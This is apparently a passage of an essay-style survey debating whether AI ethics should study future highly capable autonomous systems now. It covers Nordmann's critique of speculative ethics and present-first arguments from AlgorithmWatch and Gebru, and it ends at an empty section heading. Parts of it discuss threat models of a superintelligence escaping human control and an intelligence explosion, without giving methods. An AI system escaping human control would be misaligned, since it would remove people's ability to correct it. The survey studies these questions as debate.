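# Should AI ethics address highly capable future autonomous systems now?

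## What the question asks and how it arose

AI ethics is the study of how people should build, use and govern artificial intelligence. The term also refers to a research community that works mainly on fairness, accountability and transparency in the systems that companies and governments already run. AI ethicists disagree about whether their field should also study, teach and plan for far more capable autonomous systems, up to machines that surpass people at most tasks. Some hold the present-first view, that the field should give priority to systems now in use or close to use, while others hold the anticipatory view, that it should also start working now on highly capable future systems.

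The two views lead to different choices when time or money is limited. Suppose a lecturer has twelve weeks to teach AI ethics to computer science students. If she holds the present-first view, she fills them with actual cases, such as the recruitment screening system that Amazon discontinued in early 2017. According to Vincent Müller's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), it discriminated against women, presumably because the company had a history of doing so. Students can ask what the data contained, who lost an interview and what those applicants could have done about it. If she holds the anticipatory view, she drops two or three of these cases to cover questions that no actual case has raised yet, such as who should answer for a system that works for months without a supervisor. A funder with a single grant and a professional body drafting a guideline face the same choice.

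### The terms

Researchers in the neighbouring field of AI safety work mainly on keeping increasingly capable systems reliable and under human direction. Olle Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, says the two fields differ mostly in emphasis. Ethicists focus more on the bias, privacy problems, deepfakes and energy use of present systems, and safety researchers more on what happens once AI can compete with humanity for control. Losing that competition would be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Both fields use the word "alignment" for fitting AI to human values, but they understand it differently. According to Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control, while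 ethicists treat it as a problem of justice and ask whose values the system should serve.

"Autonomous" has several meanings in this debate. Engineers usually mean that a system acts without supervision. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, so a program that runs calculations in the background all night can count as highly autonomous. Others mean that a system sets its own goals, and the experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) vary both an AI's freedom from outside control and its generation of its own goals. Müller adds that philosophers often use a stronger notion, in which autonomy is the basis of responsibility and personhood. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) offers a useful test that applies wherever the goals came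 from. It counts a system as autonomous if nobody retains the authority to revoke or override its goals, even if a person wrote every one of them, and as a delegate if an owner still has that authority. The anticipatory view does not depend on machines choosing their own goals, because a system that pursues its owner's goal for months with nobody watching is enough to raise most of the questions.

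A highly capable future system is one that acts for long periods without supervision and matches or surpasses skilled people across most tasks. Better-known terms are defined less consistently. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that performs at least as well as people across the full range of cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) equates it with human-level ability but notes that current models already exceed people in many respects, so the first AGI will be superhuman at many tasks. In 2023, a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model, and the dispute that followed showed how much the definition matters. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the two sides largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether that counted as AGI.

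Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans in nearly every field. Transformative AI is defined by its effects, regardless of what kind of mind, if any, produces them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) traces the term to Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016 defined it as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters often use a measurable version, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth.

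### Four separate questions

People who argue about whether ethicists should concern themselves with such systems are often arguing about one of four different things:

- whether highly capable systems will come (arrival);
- whether they would be dangerous (danger);
- whether ethicists should study them now (study);
- how much of the field's effort they deserve (share).

The lecturer's syllabus depends on all four in different ways. Her view of how dangerous the machines will be affects what she would teach in the extra weeks more than whether she adds them. If she expects capable but harmless machines, she would still have reason to teach about who will own them and what will happen to the people whose work they do. Her view of how large a share of the course the topic deserves decides whether she gives it one week or six, and a person can agree that these systems should be studied while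 wanting only one week on them.

Doubt about whether highly capable autonomous systems will ever exist does not settle whether AI ethics should address them now. Huw Price and Matthew Connelly (2023) give the clearest account of why in *Nature and the Machines*, a reply to the June 2023 *Nature* editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. They take no side on whether the risk is real, but they apply a rule from ordinary safety work that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone may ignore it. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put it at about 1 in 100 launches. For a technology that might threaten the whole species, Price and Connelly look instead to commercial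 aviation, which has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and they call even that rate a very crude upper bound on acceptable risk.

A sceptic might give a 1 in 100 chance that highly capable systems arrive during her students' working lives, and a 1 in 100 chance that, if they do, the result is a catastrophe. The combined probability is 1 in 10,000, which is a thousand times the aviation figure. By this rule, she should still want somebody to study the matter, even though she doubts both the arrival and the danger. Müller reaches the same conclusion more directly, arguing that even someone who finds the arguments against superintelligence compelling may be wrong, and that the stakes are high enough to justify discussion at a very low probability.

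The arithmetic is weaker than it looks. Aviation's rate comes from counting millions of flights, while the sceptic's figures are guesses about something that happens once or not at all. More importantly, the rule covers which risks one may ignore, but not whether an ethicist can do anything useful about them. A lecturer who thinks nobody can learn anything reliable about such systems in advance may accept every number above and still refuse to give up her cases.

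The inference also fails in the other direction. Someone may be sure that highly capable systems are coming and that they are dangerous, yet think that ethicists should leave them to engineers. Müller gives a reason for this view, although he does not use it for this purpose. He holds that a problem belongs to ethics only if we do not readily know what the right thing to do is, and we already know that a machine should not exterminate us. This criterion leaves ethics with narrower but still important questions, including whether a company may impose even a small risk of catastrophe on people who never agreed to it, and who should have the authority to decide.

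Häggström ties the questions more closely together. He treats whether existential risk is real as a core issue in the dispute, and grants that if the risk were only "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story", as the AI ethicist Meredith Whittaker has called it, there would be a strong case for spending the resources elsewhere. If Price and Connelly are right, this concession supports only those critics who are almost certain that the risk isn't real.

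### From Wiener to 2026

The worry is much older than either research community. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued against the belief that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it. Checkers programs of the day could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. Wiener's main concern was that machines act so fast that people, who can in principle understand and criticise what they do, may manage it only long after the criticism could have helped. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped six months earlier. He wrote that we had therefore better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really ...". Wiener ends with something close to the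 anticipatory view, a duty to use our imagination fully to examine where new powers may lead.

Wiener credited the prediction of machine dominance to the Victorian writer Samuel Butler. Alan Turing had said in 1951 that at some stage we should expect machines to take control, as Muehlhauser (2012) records. The statistician I. J. Good added a mechanism. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good (1965) begins *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by asserting that human survival depends on building the machine early, though it is easy to remember his argument only as a warning. He also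 thought it more probable than not that somebody would build one within the twentieth century, a forecast that Vernor Vinge later quoted in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Nobody did, and people who doubt predicted dates for superintelligence can fairly cite this one.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the subject its modern form in *Superintelligence* (2014). The book's most consequential claim for ethics is the orthogonality thesis, that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence. Müller contrasts this with a Kantian tradition in which more rational agents better understand what is moral and are better able to act on it. If the Kantians are right, a superintelligence might be trusted to work out how to behave, but if Bostrom is right, its makers have to make the moral decision about what it should value in advance.

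Around the same time, the two research communities took shape. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) dates their formalisation to the mid-2010s, when organisations were beginning to adopt AI. AI safety grew out of the work of Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and AI ethics grew out of critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of technology. The two main ethics conferences, AIES and FAccT, both began in 2018.

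The dispute became public in the spring of 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and colleagues replied within days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023). They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but objected that it addressed none of the existing harms, including the exploitation of workers, large-scale data theft and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" shifts responsibility from the people who build AI systems to the systems themselves. Margaret Mitchell, one of the statement's four signatories, told Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their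 research* (2023) that ignoring active harms is a privilege some people do not have.

On 30 May, another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also called it crucial to address the harms that AI already causes, but this did little to calm the dispute. In June, *Nature*'s editorial made two objections. The first was that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages nations to race for it and weakens the case for regulating the industry. The second was that such talk lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation.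 Both objections concern the effects of talking about such systems, so both could be correct even if the systems were certain to arrive.

Häggström, who places his own contributions mostly on the safety side, finds that calls for the other camp to step back come overwhelmingly from ethicists. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) provides some support for this. It used a language model to classify 3,555 papers from the two fields and found outright rejection of the other field's framing in 1.48 percent of ethics papers and 0.34 percent of safety papers. The difference is real, but both rates are very low. Most papers (95.4 percent) did not engage substantively with the other field. This does not imply hostility, since a paper on facial recognition may have no reason to mention superintelligence.

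They also found attempts to imagine a world after AGI only in the safety papers, which bears more directly on the lecturer's syllabus. Their ethics papers all come from AIES and FAccT, so the finding doesn't cover philosophy journals and books, but the anticipatory view has produced little at the field's own main conferences. Researchers are less divided than their papers. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one camp, yet by their keyword count, 51 percent of researchers with two or more papers had used the vocabulary of both.

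Positions outside universities have hardened. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that the organisation behind the 2023 letter moved from calling for a "pause" to calling for a "prohibition" in its late-2025 Statement on Superintelligence.

### "Near-term" and "long-term"

Much of the literature sorts these concerns into "near-term" issues, such as bias and privacy, and "long-term" ones, such as loss of control to a superintelligence. Häggström proposes abandoning these labels. He argues that it is confusing to call an event "long-term" when many leading experts think it may happen this decade. In 2020, the most ambitious forecast available, by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, gave a median of three decades until the arrival of transformative AI. By the middle of 2024, many estimates had fallen below ten years, and they tended to be shorter among people closer to San Francisco.

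The objection to the labels does not depend on whether the experts are right. They could be wrong, as Good was, and people who live near the AI companies may know more about the technology or may just be catching each other's enthusiasm. Calling superintelligence "long-term" presupposes that it will arrive late, so a lecturer who classifies it that way has already half decided to leave it for a later course. The word also suggests longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future matter enormously, which Gebru and her co-authors call a dangerous ideology. But someone can fear a catastrophe within ten years without having any opinion about people who will live thousands of years from now. Häggström still accepts the core longtermist argument for AI safety, but he has grown less keen on using it in public debate because it may lead listeners to think the matter is not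 urgent.

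## The objection that ethics should not reason from imagined technology

A lecturer who refuses to teach about future machines because nobody can reason well about them can draw on a dispute that began with nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the atomic scale. In the 2000s, ethicists often wrote about what nanotechnology might allow, including brain implants that transmit thoughts, material abundance and endless life. The philosopher and historian of science Alfred Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, called this "speculative ethics" and firmly opposed it. He mentions AI only in passing, but other critics have applied his argument to fields far from nanotechnology. Shelley-Egan and De Jong (2025), in *From Nano to Quantum*, for instance, apply it to the ethics of quantum technologies.

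### From "if" to "then"

Nordmann's complaint concerns a slide in reasoning. A speaker begins by suggesting that some technology might be possible and ends with a consequence that demands attention now, and somewhere in between the possibility has turned into a fact. His clearest case is life extension. He accepts that if we could ever conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding immortality amounts to murder. He objects to what this turns into, the charge that anyone who doubts whether research can deliver immortality within a relevant period is complicit in murder. With the missing steps written in, the slide looks like this:

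1. If medicine could stop ageing, withholding the treatment might amount to murder.
2. Nobody has shown that medicine cannot stop ageing.
3. So medicine is going to stop ageing.
4. So anyone who questions the research today is complicit in murder.

Step 3 does not follow from step 2. Step 4 would not follow even if step 3 were true, because doubting that a treatment will work is different from keeping it from someone. A listener who accepts both steps ends up accepting a duty to support the research, however unlikely it is to succeed. Nordmann's version is something of a caricature, though. Aubrey de Grey, the campaigner he quotes alongside it, accuses nobody in the quoted lines and claims only that preventing a death by defeating ageing is no different from preventing one through medicine.

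Nordmann's example from AI takes up one sentence. It is the proposal, which he attributes to the futurologist Ian Pearson and many others, that if more intelligent machines gain more and more agency, legislators must change the criminal law so that courts can hold the machines themselves responsible. The condition might mean only that machines will do more without supervision. The conclusion requires much more, since criminal punishment is normally for agents who could understand what they were doing, and a program can run for months without being that kind of agent. Even if some machine were, lawmakers would still have to choose between punishing it and punishing the company that sold it. Nordmann does not analyze the example this way, but it shows how a word like "agency" can make a drastic reform seem to follow from a modest prediction.

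Extrapolating from a trend can have the same effect. In 2002, paralysed patients using a brain-computer interface could spell out words at 2 bits a minute, and by 2006 they had reached 40 bits a minute, or about five letters. The draft minutes of a 2006 workshop contain a projection that, at a similar rate of progress, such patients might communicate at the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann replies that no existing trend leads to that result. Choosing letters by concentrating is a different task from transmitting a thought, so faster spelling may not bring thought transmission any closer.

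### Credulity, waste and unintelligibility

Nordmann argues that ethicists who reason from imagined technology are credulous about what people can build, waste scarce ethical concern, and ask unintelligible questions.

The charge of credulity rests on a distinction between physical possibility, or what the laws of nature allow, and technical possibility, or what people can build. Tiny robots that repair every cell in the body might be physically possible and still be beyond any engineer. Nordmann finds a similar distinction in the work of Alasdair Urquhart, whose example of something that exists only in a mathematical sense is a Turing machine that succeeds at the imitation game, meaning a program that can pass for a person in conversation. Chatbots have made that example look dated. The distinction is sound, but it doesn't settle whether a particular machine can be built, and experts have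 misjudged this in both directions. King, Whitaker and Jones, in *Speculative Ethics*, recall that biologists once thought cloning mammals was impossible.

Nordmann criticises an argument about AI that Nick Bostrom made in 2006. Bostrom wrote that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI makes a big assumption that "could well turn out to be false", and that we should therefore consider the alternative. Nordmann takes him to be inferring that the two outcomes are equally probable because we are uncertain which will happen. He compares this to creationists who want their doctrine taught because biologists cannot offer absolute proof of evolution. The comparison is unfair. Bostrom's words commit him only to a substantial probability of human-level AI by 2050, not to even odds, and Nordmann should have asked what evidence he had for it. Twenty years later, it is hard to call the absence of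 human-level AI in 2050 a safe assumption.

The argument from waste is that ethical concern is scarce, and ethicists who devote it to incredible futures have less for developments already under way. In one book on nanoethics, the editors had argued that even remote disruptive scenarios merit attention, because raising an irrelevant concern does less harm than being unprepared. Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, answer that this leaves out the other work ethicists could have done. Ethicists debated the threat to privacy from mind-reading machines that did not exist, and mostly overlooked deep-brain stimulation, a treatment for Parkinson's disease that can also alter moods and even personalities. The example shows that ethicists neglected something important, but whether the papers on mind-reading caused the neglect is an empirical question.

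The charge of unintelligibility is the most philosophical. Nordmann holds that we cannot imagine ourselves as something other than we are, so we cannot say what an improved humanity would be. He wonders, for example, whether the world would be better with more people like Gandhi or Martin Luther King, or whether a crowd of them would start beating each other up. Advocates of enhancement avoid this difficulty, he says, by treating a person as a set of functions, such as intelligence and strength, and asking whether each could be increased. They then stop considering the whole person, living among others, whose life was supposed to improve.

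### The conditionals Nordmann accepts

Nordmann allows some claims about the future that begin with "if". In a footnote he considers the claim that, if current warming trends continue, the Netherlands will be under water within a few decades. He does not object to it, because people used it to ask whether we have reason to believe that the trends will continue and whether we can do something to stop them. Both questions are about the present and the past, and for Nordmann only present conditions determine whether the "if" can come true. The reasoning about climate also assumes no new capabilities or dramatic breakthroughs in basic science.

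These remarks and the life-extension case suggest three questions to ask about any claim that we must act now on a technology that may come. Which present facts bear on whether it will come, and has anybody checked them? Does getting there require a breakthrough that nobody knows how to make, or a jump from one task to another, as with the spelling patients? Is the evidence that the technology will come strong enough to support the proposed response? Thin evidence may justify a research project but not a change in the criminal law.

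Nordmann's climate example supports more ethical reasoning about the future than he intends. He remarks that nobody is calling for ethical consideration of life in a world under water. But people on a low-lying island have good reason to ask now where they would go, who would owe them a home and whether a country without land is still a country. They can ask these questions while scientists are still working out how fast the sea will rise.

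He also accepts imagined scenarios that don't claim to predict the future. Philosophers have long used demons and brains in vats, and he thinks they learn from such scenarios without believing them. Johnson and Romanis (2023), in *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics*, describe a recent example. No artificial placenta can yet replace pregnancy, but one scholar imagined the device arriving in today's unequal health systems, where white women would choose whether to use it and black women would face pressure to do so. The scenario shows an injustice that already exists without the device.

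### Roache's defence of speculation

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008. As King and colleagues reconstruct her main argument, some speculative possibilities could bring great harm or great good. We ought to find out which ones, so that we can avoid the harms and pursue the goods, and this takes ethical judgement. We therefore ought to consider the ethics of future possibilities. Otherwise scientists work without moral guidance, and ethicists can deal only with problems that have arrived or are about to.

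King and colleagues object that, on Roache's argument, somebody would have to examine infinitely many possibilities to learn which ones matter. But a doctor cannot test for every disease either, so she starts with a rough judgement about which are likely and which are serious. King and colleagues recommend the same kind of sorting, and Roache's argument is compatible with it.

Roache cites the lawsuit that tried to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, for fear that it would create a black hole and destroy the earth. King and colleagues answer that the plaintiffs' alarm does not show that alarm was justified, and that a rule against every activity with a non-zero chance of catastrophe would forbid all chemical synthesis. They are right about bans, but Roache is defending ethical consideration of possible disasters, which is far less burdensome than prohibiting a science.

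She also imagines a child trapped in a cave, whom rescuers probably won't find alive. Most of us would be horrified if the rescuers stayed at home to save money. King and colleagues change the story so that other children are lost in other caves and there are too few rescuers to search them all. The rescuers should then go where the chances are best. That is good advice when each cave holds one child. But if the least promising cave held an entire school, the rescuers would have to weigh the number of children against the chance of saving them, and people who fear extinction from AI believe they face that kind of choice.

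Roache's example of antibiotics comes closest to the case of AI. She argues that bacteria resistant to every drug are a future problem that we are right to work on now. King and colleagues reply that resistance is already a problem. Patients infected with methicillin-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus* were more likely to die than similar patients with a treatable strain, even when the antibiotic vancomycin still worked against the resistant strain. An alternative to antibiotics would help both today's patients and those who may one day face total resistance. But King and colleagues grant that preparing for total resistance would be right even if it brought no benefit now.

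They also supply better evidence for Roache than any of her own examples, a case in which ethical work was useful although a forecast about the technology was wrong. In 1999 Francis Collins, then director of the US genome research institute, predicted that by 2010 doctors would prescribe preventive drugs on the basis of personal genetic tests. This happened on a far smaller scale than he described. But the Human Genome Project had set aside 5 percent of its budget for ethical, legal and social questions, such as how employers and health insurers may use genetic information, and King and colleagues credit that effort with helping to produce appropriate guidelines and legislation.

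The two sides end up with similar positions. Roache concedes that some possibilities are too unlikely to deserve attention, and King and colleagues accept that some improbable ones do. But King and colleagues still favour current and imminent problems by default, whereas Roache wants ethicists to start with what is most valuable, whenever it arises.

### Studying the visions themselves

Armin Grunwald, of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, takes a middle position. He accepts speculation about future technology, provided that speculators make clear what kind of knowledge supports their claims and do not present the result as applied ethics. He regards it as "explorative philosophy", which examines what a vision of the future means, what picture of human beings it contains and how far anyone can know whether it is true. Nordmann himself had recommended starting with "vision assessment",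 which means asking how credible a promise is, whether the technology would solve an acknowledged problem and what the promise implies about the present.

Suppose a company announces that AGI will cure most diseases. An ethicist can ask today, without predicting anything, which diseases remain uncured for lack of intelligence and which for lack of money, and what the company expects from the public in return. But this method only examines the promise, and it doesn't help her advise a hospital or a legislature if the company delivers.

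Grunwald's refusal to count such work as applied ethics also fits work on immortality better than work on AI. Hansson, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, likewise finds unrealistic scenarios harder to justify in applied ethics than in foundational moral philosophy, but how far this applies to AI depends largely on which scenarios are unrealistic. Rueda (2023), in *The ethics of doing human enhancement ethics*, more usefully distinguishes speculative ethics, which involves asking "what if" without trying to predict, from anticipatory ethics, which combines ethical analysis with structured study of plausible futures. Someone can accept most of Nordmann's complaints about speculation and still practise anticipatory ethics.

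*Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, a later paper by Nordmann, extends his criticism to anticipation itself. He accepts preparing for accidents in the world as we know it. Firefighters train for an airplane crashing into a nuclear power plant, for example, and they know this could happen because versions of it have happened before. But he thinks it is incoherent to anticipate a world that new technology has transformed. He argues that the people living in that world will have absorbed the technology into their values, so it is paternalistic to judge their world by ours, and that we overestimate our power if we think we can steer history towards or away from it. He adds that looking ahead can make people overlook what already exists. Policymakers who expected the latest science to decide the future of energy missed fracking, which was an old idea.

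The charge of paternalism applies only if people will be living in the transformed world and will have come to terms with it. It has no force against concern about a catastrophe that leaves nobody alive. It has little force against concern about a change within ten years, because most of the people who will live through it are alive today and already hold values of their own. The fracking example is a stronger objection, but it counts only against looking exclusively at new inventions, and an ethicist can look ahead without doing that.

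### When precursors already work

Nordmann wrote about technologies that appeared "theoretically possible at best". Much of what he doubted about machine agency no longer fits that description. Companies sell AI agents that write and run software without a person approving each step. Leading AI companies also name AGI as their goal and use that goal to raise money. Nordmann holds that one sign of a reasonable extrapolation is that it underwrites currently funded research. Funding is weak evidence that an extrapolation is correct, since hype attracts money too, but by his own standard ethicists should examine AGI.

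The test of a sound conditional gives different results for different claims about AI:

| If... | Present grounds | What they support now | Where the "then" goes too far |
|---|---|---|---|
| agents act unsupervised for months | Agents already do so for shorter periods | Deciding who answers for the harm they do | Punishing the machine |
| AI matches skilled people at most tasks | Models do so at many tasks, unevenly | Studying who will own such systems and what happens to workers | Reorganising the economy around a predicted date |
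| a superintelligence escapes human control | Arguments such as Good's, and no example | Studying the risk and who may impose it | Treating doubters as complicit in extinction |

The charge of credulity is much weaker than it was against the claim about unsupervised agents, which only requires machines to do more of what they already do, but it is still serious against confident claims about superintelligence. Anyone who reasons from better programming agents to a machine that outwits humanity has to show that one leads to the other, and the workshop on brain-computer interfaces failed to show such a connection in its own case. Good's intelligence explosion is a possible connection, but whether each machine can design a better one is a question of fact. The philosopher Seth Lazar would limit anticipation to futures that we can reasonably understand from today's technology and institutions.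 Dismissing AI because nanotechnology disappointed is the opposite error, and Shelley-Egan and De Jong also warn against it, calling it the "nothing-new trap".

The objection that imagined futures are unintelligible hardly applies to questions about who should answer for an unsupervised system or who may expose others to a risk of extinction, because these questions are about people as they are now. It is still a good objection to detailed accounts of how a humanity transformed by superintelligence ought to live.

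Nordmann's rule against dropping the "if" holds up best. A lecturer breaks it when she tells her students that superintelligence is coming and that they must prepare for it, without explaining the basis for the prediction. His point that ethical concern is scarce also holds, because even a lecturer who is certain that such systems are coming has only twelve weeks to teach. But his claim that urgent present problems will go without attention if ethicists study future systems is also a conditional. He supports it with examples of neglected problems, and by his own test he would also have to show that those problems would have received attention if ethicists had not studied future systems.

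## The case for putting present systems first

A lecturer can reject Nordmann's objection and still keep all twelve weeks for actual cases. She may think that ethicists can reason about future machines but would do more good by working on present ones. People who hold this view tend to give several separate reasons: present systems have identifiable victims, talk of superintelligence serves the companies that build AI, the causes of any future catastrophe are already at work, and AI spreads too slowly to take us by surprise. Someone can accept one of these reasons and reject the rest.

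### What AlgorithmWatch holds

AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit in Berlin and Zurich that investigates automated decision-making, published a careful statement of this view in September 2025. Its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), states that the organisation "takes long-term risks seriously but rejects AGI as the sole focus". Almost nobody wants AGI to be the sole focus, and rejecting that still leaves room for teaching about future systems. AlgorithmWatch goes further by concentrating its own work on challenges that exist now or will exist soon. It develops ways to assess how systems affect people's fundamental rights, tests whether chatbots mislead voters and investigates the conditions of the workers who train AI.

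Loi and colleagues accept that future people matter, but they object to counting a 1 percent chance of extinction as the loss of 1 percent of everyone who might ever live. They argue that, on this count, the risk outweighs any injustice to people alive today, and respect for the rights of the living never comes first. They add that the 1 percent is only an opinion collected from experts, unlike the odds of a coin toss, which anyone can check by repeated trials.

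This is a good objection to longtermist arithmetic, but the anticipatory view does not need it. By the same sort of calculation, a 1 percent chance of killing the eight billion people now alive already amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Someone who dislikes calculating with lives can still object that those people never agreed to the risk. The basis for the 1 percent figure remains in doubt.

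### Known victims

Investigators could in principle find the women whom Amazon's screening system marked down, tell them what happened and hold the company accountable. They cannot do the same for future systems, which have not yet harmed anyone.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made a version of this argument in a 2023 essay for the magazine *Noema*. All four are AI researchers and one is a vice president at Google, so the view isn't confined to critics of the industry. They give priority to the suffering that existing and soon-to-exist technology can cause, because researchers have already documented such harms and proposed remedies. They argue that legislatures can pass only so many laws a year and academics can think about only so many risks. They point out that governments already make this kind of choice about asteroids, spending little to prevent an impact that could wipe us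 out and concentrating on problems such as the transition to clean energy. Richards and his colleagues don't want to stop research on extinction from AI, and object only to the Center for AI Safety's call to make preventing it a global priority. The asteroid comparison is weaker than it looks, though, because astronomers can track asteroids and calculate their orbits, and nobody has a comparable basis for calling the risk from AI low.

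In AI Now Institute's *Frugal AI*, an interview from February 2026, Gebru also says she thinks a system meant to do everything can never be safe, because it has no defined task to test it against. A speech recogniser should output the words spoken, so anyone can check whether it works. Whisper, a more general OpenAI model that doctors use to transcribe notes on patients, sometimes invents text. In one of her examples, it turned a remark that somebody was wearing a necklace into a report that he had a knife and had killed people. Responsibility can be traced in a case like this because we know who made the model, who chose to use it and what it should have written.

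Her example also shows how easily victims of present systems can go unidentified. She says users don't keep the recording, so nobody can compare it with the transcript, and a patient may never learn that her file contains an invented line. Finding such people takes a lot of work, which is a reason to fund it.

But victims matter just as much when we cannot yet name them. Building codes protect people from fires even though we don't know who would otherwise have been hurt. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), written by forecasters at the AI Futures Project who expect rapid progress, makes a related argument. It rejects the assumption that people who are uncertain enough about a danger should act as if they were certain they are safe. It gives the example of early 2020, when some people dismissed the new coronavirus because predictions of a pandemic still depended on unproven assumptions.

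People whom AI has already wronged have one claim that possible future victims lack. A company owes a wrongly rejected applicant an explanation and perhaps compensation, and only work on present systems can get them for her. This is a reason to reserve a good part of the field's time for people like her, but not all of it, just as a duty to treat the sick is not a reason to stop vaccinating the healthy.

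### Who gains from talk of superintelligence

In the Democracy Now! interview *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (1 October 2026), Gebru accuses the heads of SpaceXAI, OpenAI and Anthropic of "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" instead of discussing how faulty and unreliable those systems are. She says these executives lobby to police themselves so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws. She calls the result regulatory capture, which means an industry gains control of the rules that should restrain it.

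Whisper illustrates the mechanism. A faulty transcription tool is an ordinary product, and a court can make its seller pay for the damage. If lawmakers come to regard the same kind of model as the early form of a superior mind, ordinary law looks inadequate, and the people building that mind seem best qualified to write new law. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, likewise describes technology leaders who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it.

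AGI's promoters benefit from the lack of an agreed definition of AGI. Hanna and Bender (2025) point out in *The Myth of AGI* that OpenAI defines it by performance at "economically valuable work", while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has said that he has no one-sentence definition. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues that such vagueness can sustain hype. Ordinary hype usually ends in disappointment once people see the product, but a promise to transform civilisation has no deadline to miss if it has no date. Excitement and investment can therefore continue, and meanwhile regulation looks obsolete. Belsunces Gonçalves bases this theory on promoters' statements and does not measure how those statements affected investment or law. Some promises are also easier to check than the theory suggests. According to Loi and colleagues, Sam Altman of OpenAI claimed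 that AGI could arrive in 2025. But a company that uses its own definition of AGI can decide afterwards whether it was right.

In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres trace the ambition to build AGI to a set of beliefs they call TESCREAL, an acronym for seven movements that include effective altruism, longtermism and transhumanism, which favours using technology to enhance human beings. They argue that these beliefs have roots in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics and that racist and ableist attitudes are still widespread among people who want to build AGI. In their view, the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while the language of "safety" helps the builders evade accountability.

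Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, questions whether the TESCREAL label is informative. Even if it is, an idea's origins don't determine whether it is true. Wiener feared in 1960 that machines would pursue the wrong purpose too fast for us to stop them, and his bottle factory example doesn't depend on any view about enhancing human beings. Gebru and Torres mainly explain why people want to build AGI, and they conclude that researchers should build systems for defined tasks instead, which someone who fears superintelligence could also support.

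The claim that warnings of extinction serve AI companies also needs evidence, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) finds little. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than warnings of extinction. Executives also dominated policy debates in the tobacco and energy industries, but they usually played down the risks. In 2024, whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk partly because it might burden the state's AI companies. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a pause, so the question of whose interests a claim serves applies to this paper too. Still, the veto shows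 that rules against future catastrophe can threaten the companies' business.

A rule that delays a model for six months of testing costs its maker money whether or not a catastrophe would have happened. Loi and colleagues overlook this cost. They argue that concern with superintelligence costs companies nothing, because either AI stays controllable and profits are safe, or it doesn't and profits no longer matter, but this accounts only for the cost of the catastrophe itself.

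They have a better point about inevitability. If everyone assumes that AGI is coming, the debate turns to how to align it, and nobody asks what kinds of AI we want or who should develop them. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) similarly call total automation only one direction AI could take, another being tools that make human workers more capable. This is another reason to keep the "if" that Nordmann insisted on. Yet people can fear superintelligence without believing it is inevitable, and those who now want to prohibit it clearly think it can be avoided.

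If Gebru is right that executives use the subject of future systems to shape the rules, ethicists who refuse to discuss it leave it to the executives. Her own remedy is more promising than silence. In Scientific American's *Timnit Gebru*, an interview from the summer of 2026, she asks for research funding that does not depend on corporations or the military. A course on future systems taught by someone no AI company pays would meet most of her objection.

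### Shared causes

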